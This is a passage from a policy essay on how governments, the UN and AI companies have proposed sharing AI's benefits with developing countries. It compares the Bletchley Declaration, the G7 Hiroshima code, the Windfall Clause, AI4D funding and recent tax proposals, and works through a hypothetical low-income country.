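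Guterres asked states to consider a fund for research and preparedness on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), an idea he took from a UN advisory board. In the same brief, he wanted the ITU to seek $100 billion in pledges by 2030 to connect hard-to-reach communities.

Bot Populi's *Pragmatic deal or tragic compromise*, an early critique, called the brief's diagnosis sobering but found serious problems in its detailed prescriptions.

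### How freely AI should spread

The G7 and China disagreed on what AI technology others should be able to obtain. Under the G7's Hiroshima code, developers should keep model weights in secure environments and limit access to unreleased weights. They should also test whether their systems could copy themselves or help people build weapons or attack computer networks.

China's government wanted countries to share AI knowledge and release the technology on open-source terms. It declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold other countries back. This was a fairly clear reference to the United States' controls on advanced chips, which it tightened in the same week as China's declaration.

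As written, China's terms would give a poorer country more, because they cover the means to build AI as well as its use. But the sentence about assistance begins "Efforts should be made" and does not identify who should make them. China also wanted countries to keep AI away from terrorists and under human control, but did not explain how they could do this with technology that anyone may download. The G7 had the opposite problem, because the more closely developers guard their systems, the fewer people can adapt them.

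SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, expected that the support China offered developing countries would benefit its own economy and strengthen its leadership among them. China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations (2023) sent the initiative to Guterres within days, which put it before every member state.

The Hiroshima code is the only one of the four texts aimed mainly at AI developers, so it was the natural place for a duty to share AI's benefits. Under its ninth action, developers should "prioritize" advanced AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, in support of the SDGs, and should support digital literacy. This doesn't require them to share, and a company that sold cancer-screening software to Tokyo hospitals at full price would be following the ninth action. In a statement published by GovInfo (2023), the G7 leaders called on developers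 to commit to the code, but it is voluntary and never mentions developing countries.

### "Resolve" and "welcome"

The countries at Bletchley included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Rwanda was the only one on the UN's list of least developed countries.

The signatories "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI. They warn that it could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether accidental or deliberate. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to manage them. They also agree to support a research network and to meet again in 2024.

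The governments "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help poorer countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. They do not name any such policy or say who would pay for it, and neither item on their agenda concerns development. Governments had also used "welcome", which commits them to little, for the Digital Solidarity Fund in 2005.

Governments share a commitment only if, besides describing a problem in the same words, each agrees to do something that others can later check. After Bletchley, a government's absence from the 2024 meeting would have been conspicuous, but a government that did nothing for developing countries would have broken no promise. The commitments on frontier risk were also weak, with no penalties or budget, but they were specific enough to check.

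### The money announced at Bletchley

The summit produced some funding for poorer countries, separately from the declaration. According to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and partners in Africa announced an £80 million collaboration on the first day. Britain's share was £38 million. Over five years, starting in sub-Saharan Africa, the partners would fund postgraduate training, local innovators, data that represented Africa accurately, and help with regulation.

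The British government set some goals that outsiders could check:

- bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages
- create or expand at least eight AI research labs at African universities
- help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI

This kind of benefit sharing is very different from a windfall payment. The recipients, mostly universities and researchers, get the skills and data to build their own systems, which directly addresses absorptive capacity. The sum was more than ten times what the Digital Solidarity Fund had raised, but only about 2% of the $5 billion Anthropic reportedly planned to spend. It could therefore pay for labs and datasets but not a frontier model.

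Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Swedish aid agency had started AI4D Africa in 2020, and according to AI4D, the new partnership consolidated and expanded that work. IDRC's *Combining forces* (2023) describes a group of funders with a shared vision, made up of aid agencies and a foundation. Development organisations had therefore designed most of the programme before it was announced at the safety summit.

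### A wider agenda or a wider audience?

One can read these texts as evidence that the safety agenda had widened. Governments invited several developing countries to Bletchley and announced money for Africa on the first day, though they could have discussed catastrophic risk without mentioning development. Safety and development are also connected in practice. A country with no AI specialists can't judge whether a foreign system is safe, so money for African researchers and regulators serves both aims.

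A sceptic would answer that the development passages made the texts easier to accept and required no concessions from the governments that issued them. Deleting the sentence on developing countries from the Bletchley Declaration, or the ninth action from the Hiroshima code, would leave the agenda of either text unchanged. The summit's host wanted Kenya and Indonesia at a meeting about dangers from American and British laboratories, so it had an obvious reason to mention their concerns, as China did to present itself as their champion.

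The sceptical reading explains the wording better. Governments that wanted a commitment would probably have said somewhere who would pay, how much and when. But diplomatic language can become more important after governments agree on it, as Bostrom had hoped his own vague principle would. Developing countries could now quote these words when they asked for money. What happened after 2023 is therefore a fairer test than the texts alone.

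### From a percentage to voluntary options

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact that Guterres had proposed. They agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country could take part. This gave poorer countries a permanent place in discussions about AI, which the Bletchley process had not given them.

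The text on money was more cautious. Guterres had asked for a fixed percentage of aid, but governments instead asked him for "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. These options were to take account of a proposal for a Global Fund on AI from the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The UN's progress tracker marks this step as completed because governments had asked only for a report, which Guterres submitted.

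In that report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and connections, little usable data and very few experts, while tier 4 countries develop leading models. To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. It also needs a national plan. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

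The tiers matter because finance includes loans and investments as well as grants. In tiers 0 and 1, the likely returns are often too low for the risk to attract enough private investors. Guterres expects these countries to depend on their own tax revenue, philanthropy or aid. A country in tier 2 or 3 can offer an investor a data centre with paying customers. So voluntary finance will tend to reach the countries that need it least, unless donors deliberately give to the others.

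The report also explains why one programme can't suit every country. A country in tier 0 may be best served by a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by rented cloud services. Building a large national data centre there would repeat the telecentre donors' mistake at much greater cost.

### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports warnings that whole communities could fall behind without adequate safeguards and transparency. The scientific panel presented its first report, which 40 experts had completed in three months.

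Guterres again asked for both safety, particularly for children, and access for the billions of people AI had not reached. Participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical action. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls to bridge the digital divide but reports no pledge of money.

In a *Joint statement* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026), two civil-society coalitions called for a model of AI led by the Global South and based on rights and environmental limits. A bigger share of what American and Chinese companies build would not be enough for them. At the General Assembly in September, developing countries made a related demand for more say in how AI is governed, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

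The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. In the same week, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Any UN scheme that needed money or chips from the United States would have to overcome that objection.

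### Sums pledged and sums paid

*AI for Development* (2025), a review by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), shows that Britain had raised its contribution to the Bletchley funding from £38 million to £53 million, and that the programme was due to extend to Asia. IDRC's contribution brought the total to £63.6 million. By April 2025, about a year into the five-year programme, Britain had paid out £6.5 million, or 12% of its budget. To spend the rest by March 2029, it would have to pay nearly £12 million a year, almost twice as much as in the first year.

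The new programme already had 12 research labs in 11 countries, although IDRC alone paid for two of the labs. Researchers funded by the programme had helped draft AI strategies for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda and the African Union. The FCDO counted only 1,100 people who had benefited directly in the year, and attributed those benefits to health tools from the programme's earlier phase.

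More money might not have sped this up. The FCDO lists the "limited absorptive capacity of African institutions" as a risk, because several donors were planning to invest at once and only a few institutions could manage the funds. When donors pay less than they pledged, they may have lost interest, or they may be right to wait until someone can spend the money well.

There are also signs of lost interest. The United States was among the partners in 2023, but by April 2025 Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, was describing the US aid agency's role as "previous involvement". In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, Vota (2026) found only one line for digital work in the FCDO's published aid allocations. It provides £70 million over three years, and the first year's £24 million is about 0.35% of the FCDO's programme aid. Vota could not establish whether AI4D's money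 comes from that line. If it does, AI4D would take up roughly half of it. The FCDO had also cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56% from its 2024/25 level and left digital development off its list of spending priorities.

The UN is seeking more money but is further from receiving it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for a $3 billion Global Fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is less than 2% of what Alphabet earned before tax in 2025, but about seven times what Alphabet would have owed that year if it had signed the illustrative Windfall Clause.

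Development banks may move faster than a new fund. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP were preparing to start their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). They aim to "mobilise" the money, which in development finance usually includes loans and private investment as well as grants. Governments would have to repay any loans even if AI had not made their countries richer.

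## From a firm's promise to a bargain among states

Under Bostrom's windfall pledge, a company would share its fortune, but by 2023 most benefit-sharing proposals were addressed to governments. The table lists the seven cases by date, with answers to the five questions for each.

| Case | Who is bound | Trigger | What is transferred | Who receives it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Solidarity Fund, 2003–2009 | Suppliers to public bodies that adopted the 1% rule | A signed contract | Money for local projects | Poor communities | Contract with the buyer |
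| Common good principle, 2014 | Nobody in particular | Superintelligence | Unspecified | All of humanity | Moral pressure |
| SDG technology targets, from 2015 | UN member states, politically | Adoption of the goals | Technology and knowledge on agreed terms | Developing countries | Public reporting |
| Windfall Clause, 2020 | AI companies that sign | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Cash or shares | Everyone, or projects a fund selects | Contract that a distributor can take to court |
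| Frontier AI Collaborative, July 2023 | States and donors that join | Unmet need, perhaps with acceptance of safety rules | AI systems, training and infrastructure | Underserved societies and member states | Loss of access |
| International AI Organization, August 2023 | States that seek certification | Certification | Market access and help with regulation | Certified states | Trade restrictions |
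| Government texts, 2023 | Signatories, politically | A signature | Unspecified assistance | Developing countries | Goodwill |

Of these cases, only the Digital Solidarity Fund and the Windfall Clause require companies to pay, and both do so by contract. The fund came out of the development tradition, so people working on the digital divide had tried to bind companies long before anyone drafted a windfall contract. In the three cases from 2023, no company owes anything to people abroad, and the Collaborative would pay companies as suppliers.

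The recipients' position also changed. A poor country could benefit from the Windfall Clause without doing anything, but it would have to join the IAIO to get anything from it, and might have to accept the Collaborative's safety rules to get anything from the Collaborative.

### One country, seven offers

A hypothetical low-income country has 20 million people and an average income of $700 a year. About a third of its people are online, and most speak a language that AI companies have neglected. The UN lists it among the least developed countries.

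Between 2005 and 2009, the Digital Solidarity Fund might have given a village project there about €45,000, the fund's average. Most of the money would have come from African governments and European cities. The only condition would have been a suitable local project.

Under the SDGs, the country can ask richer states and their companies for technology, but those states and companies can refuse any terms they dislike. The UN Technology Bank could help the country's ministries decide what to ask for, and Turkey's funding for the bank comes to about $43,000 a year per country.

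The common good principle gives all 20 million of the country's people a claim, but specifies neither a date nor a payer. Bostrom's illustrative pledge is more specific. If a firm earned $1.5 trillion in a year and gave away everything above $1 trillion, dividing that money equally among today's 8.2 billion people would bring the country about $1.2 billion, almost 9% of its national income.

The Windfall Clause would pay on a similar scale. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a $488 billion payment in 2060, equal shares per person would give the country $980 million a year if its population stayed the same. Nobody would have to accept a safety rule, buy a particular product or own a computer. But on 2025 profits, the Clause would have brought the country only about $1.6 million, even if Alphabet and Nvidia had both signed.

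The Collaborative would offer services instead of cash. At $6 per user per year, the price in the hypothetical health assistant example, donors could serve all 6.4 million people who are online for about $38 million a year. That is much less than the price of ChatGPT Plus, which Dennis and colleagues put at $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, or about a third of the average income in this country. But the other 13.6 million people would get nothing until someone connected them to the internet, and the government might have to accept rules on military AI first.

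The service would also have to work in the local language. In an interview for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a government policymaker said that AI without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians and asked for systems built for specific local purposes. Other interviewees stressed the need for help with hardware and skills. A Collaborative that only bought licences for an English-language model would fail to meet most of these needs.

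The IAIO would send experts to the country to monitor its few AI firms or train its regulators. Certification would also make the country eligible to buy advanced chips, though it probably couldn't afford them.

After the 2023 summit, the country might have received a university AI lab and help writing a national strategy, paid for by British and Canadian aid between 2024 and 2029, but only if it was one of the few countries the programme chose.

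The largest sums are the least likely to arrive. A 1% chance of $980 million a year has an expected value of $9.8 million a year, which is probably more than the country could have received from any scheme that existed. But the government can't use a small chance of money in 2060 to cover current expenses such as nurses' salaries.

### What the 2023 authors cited

Citations are one way to test whether the two traditions converged. The first version of Ho and colleagues' paper lists 51 works, about five of which concern development. These include the study by Vinuesa and colleagues of AI and the SDGs, Gavi's explanation of advance market commitments, and the UN climate convention's Technology Mechanism, which helps developing countries obtain climate technology. Neither *Superintelligence* nor the 2020 Windfall Clause report is on the list.

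Ho and colleagues' citations from the development tradition add little to their argument, so they are weak evidence that the tradition prevailed. They cite the SDG study for one remark, that access to AI might greatly promote prosperity and stability. Gavi appears in a footnote as an example. The climate mechanism and a paper on technology transfer in Africa support a phrase about building absorptive capacity.

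The authors knew of the Windfall Clause even though they left it out, since one of them had helped to write it. They cite two other works that O'Keefe co-wrote, on regulating frontier AI and on governing computing power, as well as Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the Baruch plan. They were drawing on the same circle of researchers, but on its work about controlling AI rather than sharing the profits.

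The two literatures do appear together in the 2025 report. Dennis and colleagues cite the Windfall Clause and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formal race model, as well as Goh and Vinuesa on AI and the SDGs. They discuss the Clause as one option for sharing money and give sustainable development as a reason to share benefits. Judging by citations, the two literatures met about two years later than the 2023 proposals suggest.

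### Who moved between the projects

The papers overlap more in people than in citations. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the 2020 Windfall Clause report and Ho and colleagues' 2023 paper, and was working at Google DeepMind by the time of the second. Miles Brundage commented on the first and co-wrote the second. Ben Garfinkel, who also co-wrote the 2020 report, commented on the 2023 paper and the 2025 report. O'Keefe also commented on the 2025 report.

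The clearest link to the development side is Katya Klinova, the UN co-author of the 2025 report, who had also commented on the Windfall Clause.

Most of these people were AI governance researchers throughout. Their careers are much stronger evidence that one community took its interest in sharing into new projects than that two communities met. Projects with an author in common can also rest on different ideas. Dafoe helped write a contract that would take money from AI companies, and then a proposal under which donors would pay those companies.

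### Which ideas survived

The Collaborative kept much of the development tradition's practical knowledge and would have paid for education and infrastructure as well as AI. It also kept the tradition's main weakness, its reliance on voluntary donors. The IAIO kept much less of this knowledge, mainly the idea of training officials in poorer countries.

The most durable idea from the windfall tradition was that sharing the gains makes a race to develop AI less dangerous, though the idea now applied to states instead of firms. The preference for acting early also partly survived, since Ho and colleagues argue that some challenges may need international action before the risks materialise. But their argument supports building institutions early, whereas the Windfall Clause would have fixed a payment in advance.

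The 2023 proposals dropped the profit threshold, the equal claim of every living person, and the argument that developers owe people compensation for exposing them to risk. Those parts had explained why a company owed something and when it had to pay. As a result, the proposals explain who must provide benefits less well than the Windfall Clause did, though they give a better account of what poor countries can use.

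Some of the missing ideas remained in philosophy. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh still argue that everyone has a claim to material benefit from AI, which they distinguish from a right to help govern it. They expect that delivering the benefits will take a mixture of open models, free services, state provision and coordinated global action, but they don't offer a detailed plan.

### Why states replaced the winning firm

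In The Windfall Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues defined a "firm" broadly enough to include a nation or university that built AI, but they focused on private companies because these led the field and had duties to shareholders. Several things could explain why attention then moved to governments.

By 2023 several companies were building leading models, so a single winner looked less likely. Splitting profits among several firms would greatly reduce the total owed under the Clause's illustrative rates, which rise steeply with each firm's profits as a share of world output. Suppose AI profits come to 2% of world output, or about $2.3 trillion in the 2025 economy. A single signatory earning all of it would owe about $245 billion. Four signatories earning equal shares would together owe about $19 billion, because none would reach the 20% rate.

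That is a good reason to redesign the Clause, perhaps by applying the threshold to the whole industry, but it is a weaker explanation of what researchers did. O'Keefe and colleagues had already considered a market with a few dominant firms, and Ho and colleagues never cite competition between companies as their reason for turning to states.

There is better evidence that companies were reluctant. In 2025 Dennis and colleagues found only one company in the AI supply chain, OpenAI, whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold, and OpenAI was already planning to give that structure up. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh the public good against its shareholders' interests but does not oblige it to share profits. O'Keefe and colleagues had expected such reluctance to grow as a windfall became more likely.

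Where the 2023 paper's eleven authors worked may also have influenced its proposal. Five worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. It may have been easier for them to propose that donors buy AI than that AI companies give away their profits. There is no direct evidence of this, though, and OpenAI had helped pay for the Windfall Clause report.

Export controls gave governments a role that no company could take over, because a company that wants to share chips with a restricted country needs a government's permission. Ho and colleagues gave semiconductor controls as their only example of existing international efforts to control the inputs to AI. Governments have since begun to promote exports as well as restrict them. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, the US government has brokered sales to other countries on behalf of AI companies.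 But export controls explain only why sharing hardware requires states to be involved, since a company can send cash to most countries without an export licence.

Ministers were suddenly willing to discuss AI after ChatGPT, but government attention seems at most a partial explanation, because some of the researchers were already working on these ideas. Ho and colleagues thank participants in seminars held in September 2022 and June 2023, where they discussed early work on the paper. The first seminar took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the United States introduced its controls on advanced chips. Stafford and Trager's draft on a nuclear-style exchange also dates from 2022. Public attention probably made the ideas more prominent.

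The best-supported explanation is that access could help secure compliance, because the researchers give this reason themselves. Ho and colleagues suggest offering the Collaborative's technology as a reward for joining a governance regime and restricting imports of AI from uncertified countries. A company might be able to refuse service to a country, but it can't negotiate a treaty or close a border to another country's products.

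Later writers made the exchange more explicit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges a moral case for sharing with poorer countries but observes that many international agreements look more like deals. It cites the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide genetic resources get a share of the benefits from using them. In AI, a poorer country would mainly be offering to prevent misuse that might harm richer ones, so a country with little capacity to misuse AI would have very little to bargain with.

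Some of this work treats even the Windfall Clause as a bargain between rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who, if the winner keeps everything, may deploy artificial general intelligence too early because they fear coming second. If two rivals split the gains equally, coming second is no worse than coming first, so each can wait until the expected benefits justify the risk. The paper describes a windfall clause as a "treaty mechanism" that could produce this result. Such a clause protects the runner-up, but a country that was never in the race could be left with nothing.

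### What the change gained and lost

The move from companies to states brought in public authority, since governments can license data centres, inspect them and tax their owners without a company's consent. Under the Windfall Clause, a company could share the profits from a dangerous system, but the clause gave no one the power to prevent that system from being built.

Poorer countries could also become parties to an agreement rather than only beneficiaries, which partly answers the objection that sharing benefits without giving recipients a say in decisions is charity. They have often been absent from international AI initiatives. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven recent initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries, with 9% of the world's people, had each joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The UN's Global Dialogue has since given those countries a place in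 its discussions, but no control over chips or profits.

The main loss was cash, which people can spend on whatever they need most. In the imaginary country, $38 million in cash, unlike the same amount spent on AI subscriptions, could pay for vaccines or power lines that reach people who are offline.

Payment also became conditional. The Windfall Clause would have paid people for being human, regardless of their government's position on AI safety. Under a bargain between states, citizens could lose their share if their government rejects the rules.

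A firm's pledge could also have legal force. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that American courts can enforce a charitable pledge even if the donor gets nothing in return. Some states, including New York and California, require that somebody has acted because of the pledge, but a distributor could meet that test by setting up the organisation that would hand out the money. No comparable court can enforce international promises. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023, and nobody could make the others give more.

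These losses are easy to exaggerate, because no company had signed the Clause. Poor countries lost a better promise on paper, not an income.

### Three motives that conflict

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Some people want inclusive economic growth, some want countries to have technological self-determination, and others want to advance geopolitical aims, including cooperation on safety. A single programme can serve all three, as providing electricity and internet connections probably does, but more ambitious programmes are likely to require choosing among them.

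Suppose an American company, with its government's support, offers the imaginary country free AI for every school, on the condition that the ministry uses only the company's cloud service. Someone who cares mostly about growth might accept, because pupils would benefit immediately. Someone who cares about self-determination would worry that local firms could never compete, and that schools would depend on a service that another government could switch off. An American diplomat might see that dependence as the main advantage of the deal.

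Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has made plans around the gift could end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdrew. They also describe how a leading state could manufacture a bargain by restricting technology that would have spread through the market anyway, then offering to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

A donor could offer a cluster of advanced chips with monitoring built into the hardware, so that outsiders can check for dangerous uses. The chips would give local researchers far more freedom than a chatbot subscription, and the monitoring would reassure foreign governments. But the country would have to accept foreign surveillance of equipment meant to make it independent. Removing the monitoring would increase the country's self-determination but reduce safety.

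Cash avoids most of these conflicts but is less useful to a donor with geopolitical aims, unless the donor attaches conditions. That may be one reason governments have preferred other methods. Still, the sums have often been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI technology. In 2024 the US State Department launched a partnership that included $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries.

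### The return of company money

Proposals to take money from AI companies returned in 2025 and 2026, mostly as taxes or public shareholdings. Dennis and colleagues suggested that governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or that an international body could buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends, so that its income would grow as AI became more disruptive. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek has evaluated windfall clauses, taxes on robots and computing power, and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

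Some companies have encouraged this. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Dario Amodei suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax to pay for a basic income. The trigger would be a permanent fall in the demand for labour, not a level of profit. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, according to the newsletter *Wind of change*.

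A company has good reasons to prefer a tax to a Windfall Clause. A tax would also apply to its competitors, whereas a company that signs the clause could lose investors to a rival that refuses. Supporting a tax also costs the company nothing until a legislature passes one.

The most ambitious plan, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would go much further than the Clause and give the American public half of the largest US AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay a first dividend of 5%, or about $1,000 for everyone in the United States. As McNeal describes the bill, the imaginary country would get nothing. If the fund instead divided the same $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43, and the country would receive roughly $850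 million a year.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues expected national taxes to mainly benefit people in the country that adopted them, and the same would be true of national plans like this one.

Voluntary pledges have also returned in a looser form. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signers, asks people who benefit from AI to share their gains and support an unconditional income for everyone. The pledge is closer to Bostrom's original norm than to the Windfall Clause because it relies on a public commitment rather than a distributor who can sue.

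Two tax proposals might do more for the imaginary country. In *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, Saadoun (2026), an adviser at Human Rights Watch, sees a UN tax treaty as a chance to tax multinational technology companies better. Saadoun adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. A treaty could give poorer governments their own revenue, so they would not have to ask a donor for money every year.

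*Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, notes that a few rich countries host most advanced chips and leading AI companies, and so can decide how to tax them. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, is a tax on use. The paper argues for usage-based taxes that would benefit countries without chips as well as those with them.

If people and businesses in the imaginary country spent $30 million a year on foreign AI services, a 10% tax on that spending would raise up to $3 million. That is nearly twice what the Windfall Clause would have paid the country on 2025 profits, and the government could start collecting now. But the companies might raise their local prices to cover the tax, as suppliers could under the Digital Solidarity Fund's 1% rule. The country's own users would then pay for much of the benefit.
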